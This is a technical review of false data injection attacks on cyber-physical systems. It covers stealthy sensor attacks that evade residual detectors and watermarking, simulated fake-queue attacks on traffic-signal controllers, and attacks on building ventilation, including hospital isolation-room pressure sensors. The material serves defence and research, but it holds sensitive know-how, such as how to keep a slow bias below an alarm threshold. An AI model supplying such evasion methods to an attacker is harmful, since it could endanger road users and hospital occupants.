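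These guarantees assume an exact linear model, sensors without noise, and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that works under stricter conditions. Real sensors are also noisy, and *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) explains that small attacks are hard to distinguish from ordinary errors.

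### Why the guarantee fails where sensors are sparse

All of this depends on redundancy, and most streets have no counter. Suppose a main road has one counter before a side street and one after it, but none on the side street. Both counters report 100 vehicles. If an attacker lowers the second reading to 80, the software calculates that 20 vehicles turned off. With two readings and two unknowns, *m* − *n* is zero, so the residual is zero and falsifying one counter is enough to avoid detection. A counter on the side street would reveal the contradiction.

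If even true readings would not determine the system's state, software cannot correct any false sensors. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a city model with counters on only 1.18% of its street segments. A digital twin may still show a flow on every street, but most of those numbers come from the model's assumptions. Adding ten counters to roads that already have one would not help determine the flow on streets that have none.

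### Attacks that develop over time

Live systems also compare each reading with a prediction from earlier ones. A common linear model is

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + v_t$$

where *u* is the command, *y* the readings, *w* random disturbance and *v* sensor noise. *A* describes how the state develops by itself, *B* how commands affect it and *C* how sensors measure it. A Kalman filter predicts the next reading, and the residual is the prediction error. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, classify attacks on such systems by what the attacker knows, what data they can read and what they can alter.

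In a **replay** attack, the attacker records normal readings and plays them back while doing something harmful, as the Stuxnet malware did at uranium enrichment plants in Iran. The attacker doesn't need to know the system's equations. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues) shows that under some common control methods, a replay becomes indistinguishable from normal operation once the initial mismatch between the recording and the software's estimate fades. Replay works best in steady conditions. A classroom's readings from 10 a.m. on Monday may look right at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, but not at midnight. A signed timestamp exposes a recording that an attacker inserts in the network.

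**Slow bias.** An attacker can also change a reading so gradually that the filter follows it. Take the outdoor carbon dioxide sensor from the earlier example, where the true level is 420 ppm and every classroom's target depends on the reading. Suppose the filter expects the level to stay the same and corrects its estimate by 20% of each residual. If the attacker adds another 1 ppm every minute, the residual *r* develops as

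$$r_{t+1} = (1 - 0.2)\,r_t + 1$$

and settles at 5 ppm. After five hours the sensor reads 720 ppm and the estimate is 716 ppm, but an alarm set at 20 ppm has stayed silent. If residuals normally vary by 10 ppm, averaging the last 60 would reduce that variation to 1.3 ppm and reveal the steady 5 ppm shift. An attacker who moved at a quarter of the speed would usually escape that test too, but would need 20 hours. A fixed upper limit on plausible outdoor readings would catch both.

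*False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) analyses attackers who control some of the sensors that feed a Kalman filter. The error in the filter's estimate can grow without limit only if the system has a deviation that does not die away and the attacker can imitate it. The outdoor filter has such a deviation because it models any change as permanent. A room's carbon dioxide level drifts back towards a value set by its occupants and airflow. With a 45-minute time constant, the same filter and a 20 ppm alarm, an attacker who holds the residual constant just below the alarm threshold can shift the estimate by at most about 180 ppm. That limit applies only if the software is given the number of people present. If it infers the number from the same sensor, it can attribute a falsely low reading to there being fewer people in the room.

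An attacker who can alter both commands and sensor readings can hide the physical effect of a false command. If closing a damper raises the carbon dioxide level by 10, 20 and then 30 ppm, the attacker subtracts the same amounts from the readings. The software then receives exactly what it would have received without the attack. The attacker needs an accurate model of the room, because any error in the subtraction appears in the residual.

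Sometimes the attacker does not need to alter a reading. If one sensor measures the mixed air from two rooms, an attacker could cut the airflow to one room and increase it to the other so that the mixture stays the same. Weerakkody and colleagues describe the general form, a "zero dynamics attack", in which the system's state changes but the effects on the readings cancel out.

*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) gives a counterpart of *a* = *Hc* for linear systems that change over time, in which an attack is undetectable from the control room if the changes to commands and readings together form a pattern that the plant could produce. The paper also proves that a monitor can detect any attack that affects the plant's behaviour if it has access to the commands that reach the plant and the readings before anyone alters them. In the classroom,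 that monitor would be beside the damper, where it could register a command to close while the air was already stale. Industrial monitors are usually at the control station instead.

Attackers may also accept some risk of detection to cause a larger effect. *Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems* (Ye and Tang, 2025) calculates this trade-off for a linear approximation of a chemical plant. The method ranks sensors by how much disruption an attacker could cause through each one and how detectable the attack would be. A plant owner could use the ranking to decide which sensors to protect first.

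Other recent work tests the pattern of residuals as well as their size. In *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026) fit a linear model to normal operating data, then check whether the average and correlations of the latest 60 residuals differ from normal. This can reveal false readings that are individually plausible but no longer vary together as they should, though not an attack that leaves every residual unchanged.

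### Watermarking and its cost

The tests so far only watch the system. Watermarking adds a small secret signal to the commands and checks whether its effect, or echo, appears in the readings. A recording made yesterday contains yesterday's echo, so it fails the test. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) illustrates the idea with a simple model:

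$$y_{t+1} = ay_t + bu_t + w_t$$

If the controller adds a secret signal *s* to its command *u*, the next reading should change by *bs*.

Suppose that opening a damper by one percentage point lowers the next minute's carbon dioxide reading by 1 ppm, and that readings otherwise differ from the prediction by about 10 ppm. Each minute, the software secretly moves the damper 5 points above or below its planned position. The resulting 5 ppm change is too small to recognise in one reading. Over 36 readings, random variation in the average falls to 1.7 ppm, a third of that change, so the software can detect when the change is missing. If the movements are half as large, detection takes 144 readings, or nearly two and a half hours.

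A stronger watermark signal detects attacks faster but disturbs the equipment more. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) describes this as giving up control performance in return for detection. In a simulated system of water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues used a watermark that exposed a replay attack but raised the control cost, a combined measure of deviation and effort, by 30%. A damper motor that moves every minute would also wear out sooner.

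*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proves that in a linear system, if the actuators are honest and the signal stays secret, a sensor that passes the tests can add essentially no distortion on average over the long run. This does not rule out a short attack. Weerakkody and colleagues warn that an insider might predict the signal if a weak random number generator produces it. An attacker who can read the commands can simulate the correct echo.

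Watermarking is also weak against an attacker who adjusts live readings instead of replacing them. Subtracting 300 ppm from each genuine reading leaves the watermark's echo intact, so only the ordinary residual test can detect the change. Attacks tailored to the plant can pass both the watermark and residual tests. Weerakkody and colleagues therefore propose adding physical components whose behaviour changes according to a secret sequence, so that an attacker who doesn't know the sequence could not imitate them.

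No watermark can protect a sensor whose reading does not respond to any command, because *b* is zero in the equation and there is no echo to find. The school's outdoor carbon dioxide sensor is one example, since no damper in the building noticeably changes the air outside. A counter on a motorway entering the city is another if the city's signals do not affect the traffic there. For the same reason, Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues rule out watermarking for pedestrian counters. Such sensors need a trustworthy second measurement.

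### What carries over to learned, nonlinear twins

Many digital twins use neural networks or other nonlinear models, where doubling an input does not simply double its effect. The argument behind *a* = *Hc* still works. If the readings are *h*(*x*) + *e* for some nonlinear function *h*, the attacker adds

$$a = h(x + c) - h(x)$$

The sensors then report *h*(*x* + *c*) + *e*, exactly what they would report if the false state were real. No test of those readings alone can tell the false state from a real one, whatever model it uses. The attack is harder to carry out because the required change now depends on the current state.

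*AC False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2024) designs such attacks for the full nonlinear equations of a grid and identifies calculating *h* at the false state as the main obstacle. Keeping the model secret may not be enough to prevent them. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) presents a method that does not require knowing the electrical properties of the lines.

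The table lists what each result assumes and how much of it applies to a learned twin.

| Result | Assumptions | What the attacker needs | In a learned, nonlinear twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching changes, *a* = *Hc* | Linear relation between state and readings | Knowledge of *H* and control of every sensor the change affects | Still possible, but the attacker also needs the current state |
| Recovery with fewer than half the sensors false | Exact linear model, no noise, same sensors false throughout | To defeat it, control of at least half the sensors, or fewer where only a few sensors respond to part of the state | No general guarantee, though duplicate sensors still help |
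| Replay | Repeating conditions and an estimate that forgets its starting point | Ability to record and replace the readings | Still possible when conditions repeat |
| Slow bias | Linear filter that follows gradual change | Control of the sensor and a rough idea of the alarm limit | Still possible, but only tests can show how far it can go |
| Attack matched to the plant | Exact linear model | A good model, control of commands and usually of readings | Possible if the attacker can predict the plant accurately |
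| Watermarking | Known linear plant, honest actuators, secret signal | To evade it, the secret signal or a way to adjust live readings | The test can work, but the linear proof no longer applies |

The attacks carry over to learned models better than the defences do, because an attacker needs only one set of false readings that the model accepts, while a guarantee has to cover every possible attack. Like model drift, a learned model's errors also require wider alarm limits, which let larger false readings go undetected.

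Linear results can still be useful near a steady operating point. Kreso and colleagues checked that their model's residuals showed no pattern in normal operation, which is evidence that the linear approximation was adequate there. The approximation would need a separate check for conditions such as the first half hour of a school day, when people arrive and the fans start.

Researchers are trying to extend watermarking beyond linear systems. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that engineers can calculate a watermark's detection benefit and the resulting loss of control performance exactly for linear systems, but that these methods do not transfer easily to nonlinear ones. It instead evaluates both using limits on how strongly the system can respond to a change in its inputs. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based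 Controllers* (2026) describes a system that uses a trained model to predict how camera images should respond to the secret watermark signal, and switches to a controlled stop if evidence of an attack persists. This test does not need equations for the plant, but its reliability depends on how well the model predicts that response in conditions that were not in its training data.

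## Experiments on traffic signals

Even when a proof establishes that false data will pass a check, measuring how long drivers then wait requires an experiment. Researchers cannot deliberately cause congestion on public roads, so most of the evidence comes from simulators, which move individual vehicles through a model junction while control software sets the lights.

### Fake queues at a junction in Cologne

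Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, simulated a four-way junction in Cologne using its real layout and traffic levels. They trained the signal controller by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones earn the highest score. The controller scored higher when queues and waits were shorter. Every ten seconds, it received 16 numbers by radio: the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time for each of eight lanes. It then picked one of eight combinations of non-conflicting green lights.

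The attacker controls the reports from one two-lane approach. They can add fake vehicles to its queues, up to a cap, but cannot remove real vehicles, change the reported waiting times or alter reports from the other approaches. They can observe their own approach and the lights, but have no access to the controller's internals. To choose false reports, they record which greens follow which queues and train a copy of the controller on these records. The copy correctly predicts the controller's choice 79% of the time.

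The table shows the average waiting time over eight runs. Each run used a different random seed, a number that sets the chance events in a simulation.

| Attacker's method | Up to 10 fake vehicles per lane | Up to 20 fake vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Report random extra vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Use a copy trained on one approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Use a copy trained on all approaches | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
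| Always report the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

In a separate test with ten seeds and a cap of ten, Saleh and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the controller's internal weights. The average wait reached 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 for the one-approach copy, a difference within random variation. When they also removed the limits on what the attacker could report, the average wait rose to 56.4 seconds.

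Most of these results come from one trained controller, which was unusually easy to attack. Saleh and colleagues trained five more in the same way, and adding up to ten fake vehicles per lane raised the average wait across those five from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. A doubling is therefore a better estimate of the attack's effect than the near-tripling in the table. The attack also worked when traffic was 20% lighter or heavier.

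A fixed-time plan, which ignores traffic reports, produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds at the same junction. The learned controller therefore cut the average wait by 33.6 seconds when nobody attacked it. The attacker with the one-approach copy undid about 30% of that reduction with ten fake vehicles per lane and 65% with twenty. Only the unrestricted attacker made waits longer than they were under the fixed-time plan.

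### Why knowledge of the controller adds so little

An attacker with access to the weights can calculate how a change in each input would affect the controller's choice. This is most useful when the attacker can change many inputs in either direction. An unrestricted attacker can raise or lower all 16 inputs, for example to make a full approach look empty and an empty one look full. In the restricted attack, the attacker can only increase two queue lengths. An attacker who follows the calculation therefore tends to raise both to the cap, which is the same as always reporting the maximum. Random inflation causes less delay because its reports usually fall below the cap.

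The copy lets the attacker choose between causing general delay and getting more green time for their own approach. The attack that used it acted in 77% of decisions instead of all of them. Another method, which sent false reports only when the copy scored its top options almost equally, acted in about 4% of decisions and caused no measurable delay. Saleh and colleagues did not tune that method for this junction, but the result suggests that an attacker may have to send false reports persistently, which gives a detector more evidence.

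Keeping the controller's design secret therefore offers little protection. Security depends more on which reports the system accepts. The cap in the experiment was an assumption, and a real system has one only if its software enforces it. If vehicles follow one another two seconds apart, at most five can join a lane's queue in ten seconds, so software could reject a sudden jump of ten. An attacker could evade that check by adding the fake vehicles gradually. But a fake queue never crosses the stop line, so a detector there would expose it once the light turned green.

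An owner also needs to know how many credentials the attack would require. The attacker described by Saleh and colleagues needs either a compromised device that reports the queue for the whole approach or several false vehicle identities. They do not claim that one authenticated vehicle could pose as ten.

### Who bears the delay

With up to ten fake vehicles per lane, the average wait on the attacker's own approach to the junction fell by half a second, from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. On the other three approaches, it became more than four times as long, rising from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds.

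The attacker's approach to the junction had a green light 66% of the time, up from 46%. Traffic was delayed because the controller gave green time to vehicles that did not exist. Constant switching was not the cause, since the controller switched phases less often and the junction therefore spent less time on yellow.

The average waiting time for the whole junction rose enough for an operator to notice, but it would not show which roads had longer waits. Checking only the compromised approach would be misleading, because traffic there flowed slightly better than usual. Traffic centres should therefore record waiting times separately for each approach, using detectors that the vehicle reports cannot influence.

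### Earlier attacks using connected vehicles

Research on false vehicle reports goes back to at least 2018, when Chen, Yin and colleagues studied I-SIG in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*. I-SIG is a traffic signal controller, sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, that uses radio reports from connected vehicles. It had reduced total delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California.

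The attacker in this study has one vehicle with valid credentials and sends correctly signed but false reports of its position and speed. Chen and colleagues tried every false report available to the attacker on simulated traffic. The most harmful reports increased total delay by 68.1% on average, making it 23.4% higher than without I-SIG (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234).

One vehicle among about a hundred could add this much delay because the roadside computer was too slow to plan far ahead. It planned only two stages of the signal cycle and tried to serve every vehicle within them, so one late arrival could extend a green light while other vehicles waited. When Chen and colleagues set the software to plan five stages, the increase in delay fell to 11.5%.

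However, this improvement depended on nearly all vehicles having radios. When fewer do, I-SIG estimates how many vehicles without radios are waiting, and a false report can make it infer a long queue. Chen and colleagues tested this on a model of a real junction, using an hour of traffic they had filmed and counted. With five-stage planning and radios in 25% to 75% of vehicles, repeated attacks raised total delay by 133% to 193%. Left-turn queues overflowed and blocked the neighbouring lanes. In the worst period of one run, 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

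Other controllers had similar weaknesses. In *Falsified Data Attack on Backpressure-based Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2018), Yen, Ghosal and colleagues describe attackers who learn how a scheduling algorithm behaves, then use false data to gain priority or cause congestion. In *Secure Traffic Lights* (2020), Oza, Gerdes and colleagues simulated a replay attack on a controller that uses a traffic model, and found that false data could slow traffic even with attack detectors in place.

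Chen and colleagues' attacker had access to I-SIG's source code. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) tested an attacker without that access, who instead trained a copy of I-SIG on vehicle and signal broadcasts from 30 simulated hours. When the copy controlled the lights in place of I-SIG, delay was only 1.5% higher. One fake vehicle per attack raised total delay by 19%, and up to ten raised it by 23%. These increases are much smaller than the 68% in the earlier study, but the junctions and traffic also differed, so the gap does not measure how much access to the source code helped the attacker.

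Later attacks on learned controllers used many vehicles, real or fake. Saleh and colleagues' review covers colluding vehicles (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2023) and Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many vehicles (Irfan and colleagues, 2022). Issuing one credential per vehicle makes Sybil attacks harder, but colluding vehicles can each use their own valid credential.

Comparing radio reports with data from roadside sensors can catch many of these attacks. In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues detected at least 95% of simulated attacks on I-SIG, with a false alarm rate of up to 7%. The main difficulty was that traffic cameras can track vehicles only up to about 100 metres away, while radio reports arrive from more than 300 metres, and the fake vehicles were usually near the outer limit. The detector therefore uses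 the vehicles within camera range and a model of how drivers follow one another to estimate where more distant vehicles should be.

### False travel times in route guidance

False data can also change which roads drivers choose. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which a cart of phones moving slowly down a street made Google Maps show a traffic jam and direct drivers elsewhere.

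One study simulates a contest between an attacker who falsifies travel times and a detector that tries to recognise the attack. Both use reinforcement learning and train repeatedly against each other's best strategies. The attacker can see every vehicle's position and destination, while the detector receives only the reported travel times. The simulated drivers usually choose the route that looks fastest.

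Even with the trained detector running, the strongest attack increased total travel time by 35% and 24% on two artificial networks and by 38% on a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. The detector did better than the alternatives in the study, by 4%, 34% and 14% respectively. These results assume that a correct alarm immediately stops all further false data. A real navigation company would have to find the false reports or switch to another data source, and delays would continue in the meantime.

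This attack can affect traffic signals without altering any data they use. If false travel times send hundreds of drivers down a side road, the detectors there will correctly register a long queue. The signal controller will then respond to real congestion, so checking its detectors will not reveal the cause. A city would need to compare navigation data with its own traffic counts to detect the attack.

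### Attacks on the sensors in the road

Fake radio messages only affect signals that use connected-vehicle data. A project at the University of California, Irvine, examined how an attacker could interfere with the more common wire loops. The project description from the university's transport research institute (UC ITS), *Exploring Sensor Threats and Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Traffic Controllers*, set out plans to study magnetic interference with loops and malicious circuitry in traffic lights. In a June 2026 report of the same title, Al Faruque, Moghaddas and colleagues conclude that loops are "concerningly vulnerable" to new cyber and physical attacks.

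*Securing Intelligent Intersections*, a UC Irvine thesis, found in simulation that an attack on a junction's loops can disrupt traffic even when the junction also has cameras. The simulations covered clear weather, heavy rain and heavy fog. The attack created false loop detections and suppressed real ones, which reduced a standard measure of vehicle-tracking accuracy by about 25% and the number of vehicles getting through the junction by up to 30%.

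The cameras therefore did not prevent substantial harm. But these figures compare the combined system with and without an attack, so they do not show whether loops alone would have done worse. The benefit of adding cameras probably depends on how the software handles conflicting readings. If a compromised loop reports ten vehicles and a camera reports none, software that averages the counts will give green time to five vehicles that do not exist, and software that uses the higher count will give it to ten. Software that treats the difference as a fault can ignore both readings.

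Bad weather makes it harder to choose which sensor to rely on. UC ITS's *Can Combining Traffic Sensor Data Make Our Roads Safer?*, a policy brief from the same project, notes that changing environmental conditions also affect loops. In fog, a camera may miss real vehicles that a loop detects, and software that always relies on the camera would leave those drivers waiting. A useful experiment would run the same attack on loops alone, cameras alone and both together, in each kind of weather.

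### What the simulations leave out

The Cologne controller receives accurate queue data until the attack begins, but real data is often much worse. The National Academies' *Data Fusion of Probe and Point Sensor Data* (2024) reports that in some agencies, more than half of the roadside sensors used for real-time monitoring are broken or badly out of calibration. Poor data would reduce the benefit of adaptive control even without an attack. Real cabinets may also receive inputs that the Cologne controller lacks. *Hardening the Economical Acquisition of Intersection Data to Improve System Integrity* (Das, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) lists radar, video and pedestrian push buttons alongside loops. Another University of California project, UC ITS's *Protecting Intelligent Traffic Management Systems from Physical Attacks*, plans to test interference from lasers, sound and electromagnetic signals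 in laboratories and real-world settings.

**Neighbouring junctions.** Most of the signal experiments model a single junction. Nearby signals could limit the damage by releasing less traffic towards a jam, but queues could also increase it by blocking the junctions behind. *Machine Learning for Cyber-Attack Identification from Traffic Flows* (2025) simulates how one compromised signal causes delays at others nearby in a model of Daytona Beach, Florida. The Cologne result does not show which effect would be larger in a particular city.

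Huang and colleagues used identical vehicle arrivals with and without the attack, which makes the comparison fair but also means that no driver avoids the congested junction. Real drivers might take another route, which would shorten the queue at the attacked signal and lengthen queues elsewhere.

In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, repeated blockages began after about 19 minutes and continued until the end of the hour. An operator watching a camera might have intervened before then. But intervening can also make waits longer. At the Cologne junction, switching to the fixed-time plan during the ten-vehicle attack would have raised the average wait from about 15 seconds to 39. An operator should know how well the backup plan performs before using it.

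I-SIG's equipment enforces minimum and maximum green times, and the experiments on it included those limits. The Cologne controller can choose the same green again every ten seconds. A maximum green time enforced outside the learned software would stop fake vehicles from keeping the light green indefinitely.

### Congestion and collisions

The attacks in these experiments cause delays. In the Cologne experiment, the controller can choose only among safe combinations of green lights, so false queue data can make it choose a poor one but cannot make it give crossing traffic green at the same time. Huang and colleagues say that attacks on I-SIG could not do this either, because the monitor in the signal cabinet would block conflicting greens.

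Some researchers raise the possibility of collisions. Oza and colleagues warn of unsafe conditions for drivers and pedestrians, and the UC Irvine project description mentions signals that let vehicles and pedestrians go at the same time. Producing such conflicting signals would normally require an attacker to interfere with the lamps or defeat the cabinet's monitor, which is a different attack from faking a queue of vehicles. An experiment would have to include the real monitor to show that conflicting signals were possible.

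Congestion could still cause injuries indirectly. A queue might reach back onto a fast road, or a driver who had waited several minutes might run a red light. Eghtesad and colleagues consider delays to emergency vehicles the most serious danger of false route data. Average delay does not capture these risks, so researchers would need to measure red-light violations, sudden braking and ambulance journey times during an attack.

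## Experiments on building ventilation

Few owners let researchers attack a working building, because the experiment could leave occupants hot, waste energy or disable equipment. *A hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testbed for cyber-physical energy systems* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives these reasons for the lack of experimental data. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulations, as it does for traffic signals.

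### Four attacks on a simulated office

In *A Flexible and Generic Functional Mock-up Unit Based Threat Injection Framework* (2021), Fu, O’Neill and Adetola simulated one floor of a medium-sized office on a hot summer day. One air handler cools the air and sends it to five zones, each with a damper that controls how much air it receives. A chiller supplies the air handler with cold water, and supervisory software uses rules from ASHRAE's Guideline 36 to send targets to the local controllers. Fu and colleagues checked the model against the US Department of Energy's standard model of a medium-sized office.

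They then overwrote or blocked one signal at a time, and also ran the four attacks in every combination. The table shows the electricity used over the day, the highest power demand and the discomfort in kelvin-hours. A zone that spends one hour 1°C outside its comfort range adds one kelvin-hour.

| Attack | Time | Energy | Peak power | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 212.6 kWh | 24.6 kW | 0.0 |
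| Fan runs at full speed | 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. | 268.8 kWh (+26%) | 28.5 kW | 0.0 |
| Chiller switches off and on every 30 minutes | Noon to 3 p.m. | 245.9 kWh (+16%) | 39.4 kW | 7.0 |
| Chiller receives no new water temperature setpoint | 10 a.m. to 1 p.m. | 214.5 kWh (+1%) | 24.6 kW | 0.0 |
| Room temperature setpoint drops from 24°C to 22°C | 1 p.m. to 3 p.m. | 279.7 kWh (+32%) | 39.4 kW | 0.2 |
| All four | As above | 299.0 kWh (+41%) | 39.4 kW | 6.5 |

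The false room temperature setpoint raised energy use the most. It added 67 kWh in two hours, while the fan attack added 56 kWh in twelve. One setpoint controls all five zones, so the whole cooling system responded. The dampers opened wider and the fan went to full speed, but the chiller was already making the coldest water it could, and the rooms never reached 22°C. After the setpoint returned to normal, the system took more than two hours to settle and used extra energy during that time.

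Switching the chiller off and on caused 7.0 kelvin-hours of discomfort, compared with 0.2 for the false setpoint. These figures, from Fu and colleagues, contradict their conclusion that the false setpoint was also the worst attack for comfort. When the chiller was switched off and on, each half hour of cooling was too short to undo the half hour without it, so the rooms drifted further from their target with every cycle. They took about four hours to recover after the attack ended. The discomfort was still mild. The five zones were out of range for a combined total of about 8.4 hours, so the average deviation was roughly 0.8°C.

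Blocking the chiller's setpoint had almost no effect. The chiller kept using the last value it had received, 7.5°C, while the supervisory software was trying to lower the setpoint to about 5.5°C. The water was at most 2°C too warm, and the other controllers still had accurate readings. They opened the cooling valve fully, widened the dampers and sped up the fan, which kept the rooms at 24°C. The fan and pump used more electricity and the chiller used less.

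That result depends on the temperature at which the setpoint got stuck. The setpoint normally ranges from 5°C to 10°C, and if it had stuck at 10°C on a hot afternoon, the other controllers would have had to compensate much more. A longer interruption could also have done more harm.

The four attacks increased energy use by a total of 158.5 kWh when run separately, but by only 86.4 kWh when run together. This is partly because a fan already at full speed cannot go faster when a second attack increases the demand for air. Attacks can also offset each other, because a chiller that is off half the time uses less power. When Fu and colleagues added the chiller attack to the false room setpoint, the day's energy use fell from 279.7 to 251.6 kWh, which would make the combined attack look milder on an energy bill, but discomfort rose from 0.2 to 7.1 kelvin-hours.

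A more careful attack could do more damage than these fixed patterns. *Building Intelligence with Layered Defense Using Security-Constrained Optimization and Security Risk Detection* (Sun, 2024) describes University of Central Florida research in which the attacker intercepts readings and commands and uses a model of the building to choose false ones. In simulation, this raised power use by up to 55% without making the rooms uncomfortable or triggering a standard set of fault alarms. In a second scenario, the attacker made the building's power demand climb about 19 times as fast as normal, which matters more for the electricity grid than for the people inside.

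### Real controllers in a simulated building

Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces part of the simulation with real equipment. A computer simulates the building and sends a real controller electrical signals that imitate its sensors. The controller responds as it would in a plant room, and its commands go back into the simulation, which calculates the next temperatures. According to Li and colleagues, this method gives more realistic results than pure simulation but less realistic results than a field trial, and is the most complex of the three to set up.

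Tests on real hardware are useful because a simulation has to assume how a controller behaves under attack. Fu and colleagues assumed that a controller keeps its old setpoint when it receives no new one. A real controller might instead restart or return to a default setting, and conditions in the rooms might then be better or worse than in the simulation. Li and colleagues point out that this kind of simulation study does not establish what delays a flood of network messages would cause.

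*A Cybersecurity Testbed for Smart Buildings* (Balamurugan, Granda and colleagues, 2023) describes a testbed at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies. It combines a simulated building, simulated devices, an imitation of the network that connects them and a link to physical equipment elsewhere. The attacker is another device on that network. Building simulators usually leave the network out, so they cannot show how an attack that begins with a network message affects a valve.

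In one test, the attacker held a cooling valve closed in a medium-sized office in summer. The valve normally opens when the supply air leaving the air handler is warmer than its setpoint. With the valve shut, no cold water reaches the coil, so the supply air warms up. Balamurugan and colleagues say this would make people uncomfortable or affect equipment in a space such as a data centre, but they do not say how much the temperature rises.

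The stuck valve is probably harder to compensate for than the blocked setpoint in the office simulation, because if no cold water reaches the coil, a faster fan only delivers more warm air. With the blocked setpoint, the chiller was still producing cold water, so the other controllers could deliver more of it.

NREL's other tests covered simultaneous heating and cooling, an overridden thermostat, and an outdoor air damper stuck open in winter. Balamurugan and colleagues class the damper attack as a waste of energy. Their scenarios do not include a damper stuck closed, which would cut the supply of fresh air. NREL has also published *A Dataset of Cyber-Induced Mechanical Faults on Buildings*, which pairs network traffic with measurements from a simulated building during an attack by a rogue device. Other researchers can use it to match network messages with their physical effects.

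*Emulation and detection of physical faults and cyber-attacks on building energy systems* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments that used real controllers and a real network. One was a normal run, two had equipment faults and two had attacks. The experiments tested whether software could tell the attacks from the faults, so the main result concerns detection rather than room conditions.

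Researchers can run small experiments in real buildings. In April 2023, Sun's team injected a false supply air temperature into one air handler to test a detector. The team says a video of its tools shows that someone could move a ventilation damper over the internet. Moving a damper proves that commands can reach it, but researchers would also have to measure the airflow to find out how much ventilation the occupants lose.

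### A misled pressure sensor in an isolation room

An attack on an office's ventilation may cause only discomfort or a higher energy bill, but in a hospital isolation room it could let airborne germs escape. These rooms have slightly lower air pressure than the corridor, so air flows in when the door opens. US guidelines require a difference of at least 2.5 pascals, about 0.0025% of atmospheric pressure, and at least 12 air changes an hour. A sensor measures the difference, and a controller adjusts the airflow to maintain it.

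Barua, Achamyeleh and Al Faruque (2022) found that physical interference could make these sensors report a false pressure without a network intrusion. Eight commercial sensors from five manufacturers had this weakness. In their experiments, the false readings could lead the ventilation controls to make the room's negative pressure positive, so that air would flow out. They also demonstrated the attack in a real isolation room at a biological research facility.

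Passwords, firewalls, encryption and digital signatures do not prevent this attack, because the reading is already wrong when it leaves the sensor.

The required pressure difference is so small that a small error can reverse the flow. Suppose a room should be 2.5 pascals below the corridor and its sensor reads 5 pascals too low. The controller adjusts the airflow until the sensor reads 2.5 pascals below the corridor, but the true pressure is then 2.5 pascals above it. Australian guidelines call for a difference of 15 pascals, at which the same sensor error would still leave the room 10 pascals below the corridor.

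The attack has practical limits. The interference has to reach the sensor, and it has to continue, because the ventilation responds too slowly for a brief disturbance to matter. Reversed pressure alone would not cause an infection. Someone infectious would also have to be in the room, enough germs would have to escape, and another person would have to breathe them in. Barua and colleagues showed an effect on pressure but did not measure infections.

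Barua and colleagues propose countermeasures to prevent the attack. A hospital can also reduce its reliance on a single kind of sensor. The attack targets the room's pressure monitor as well as its ventilation controls, so an alarm from that monitor is not an independent check. Older rooms used a mechanical indicator with a small ball. Barua and colleagues list its sensitivity to dust and its inability to connect to a building automation system as drawbacks, but the indicator could give staff a second reading that does not depend on the electronic sensor. Engineers could also add a local interlock that keeps the exhaust airflow above the supply airflow whatever pressure the sensor reports. The interlock would need its own trustworthy airflow measurements.

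### Controllers designed to tolerate false data

Some researchers accept that false readings will reach the controller and try to limit what it does with them. Two such designs are for buildings that adjust their electricity use to follow a target from the grid operator, usually in return for payment. Both use model predictive control, in which software predicts the effects of possible commands over a short period, chooses the best sequence, carries out the first step and then repeats the calculation.

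In the ordinary version that Sun describes, the controller chooses the airflow that minimises

$$\sum_t \left(P_t - P_t^{ref}\right)^2$$

where *P_t* is the power the building is predicted to use at time *t* and *P_t^{ref}* is the grid operator's target. The rooms must also stay within a comfortable temperature range. With accurate readings, the typical (root-mean-square) error in a simulated day was 0.9 kW. Small false changes to the room and supply air temperatures raised it to 9.8 kW without setting off the standard fault rules.

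Sun's more tolerant design assumes that the readings may be false. It chooses the airflow *m* that gives the best result under the worst plausible attack:

$$\min_m \max_{D \in S} \; E_D\left[\sum_t \left(P_t - P_t^{ref}\right)^2\right]$$

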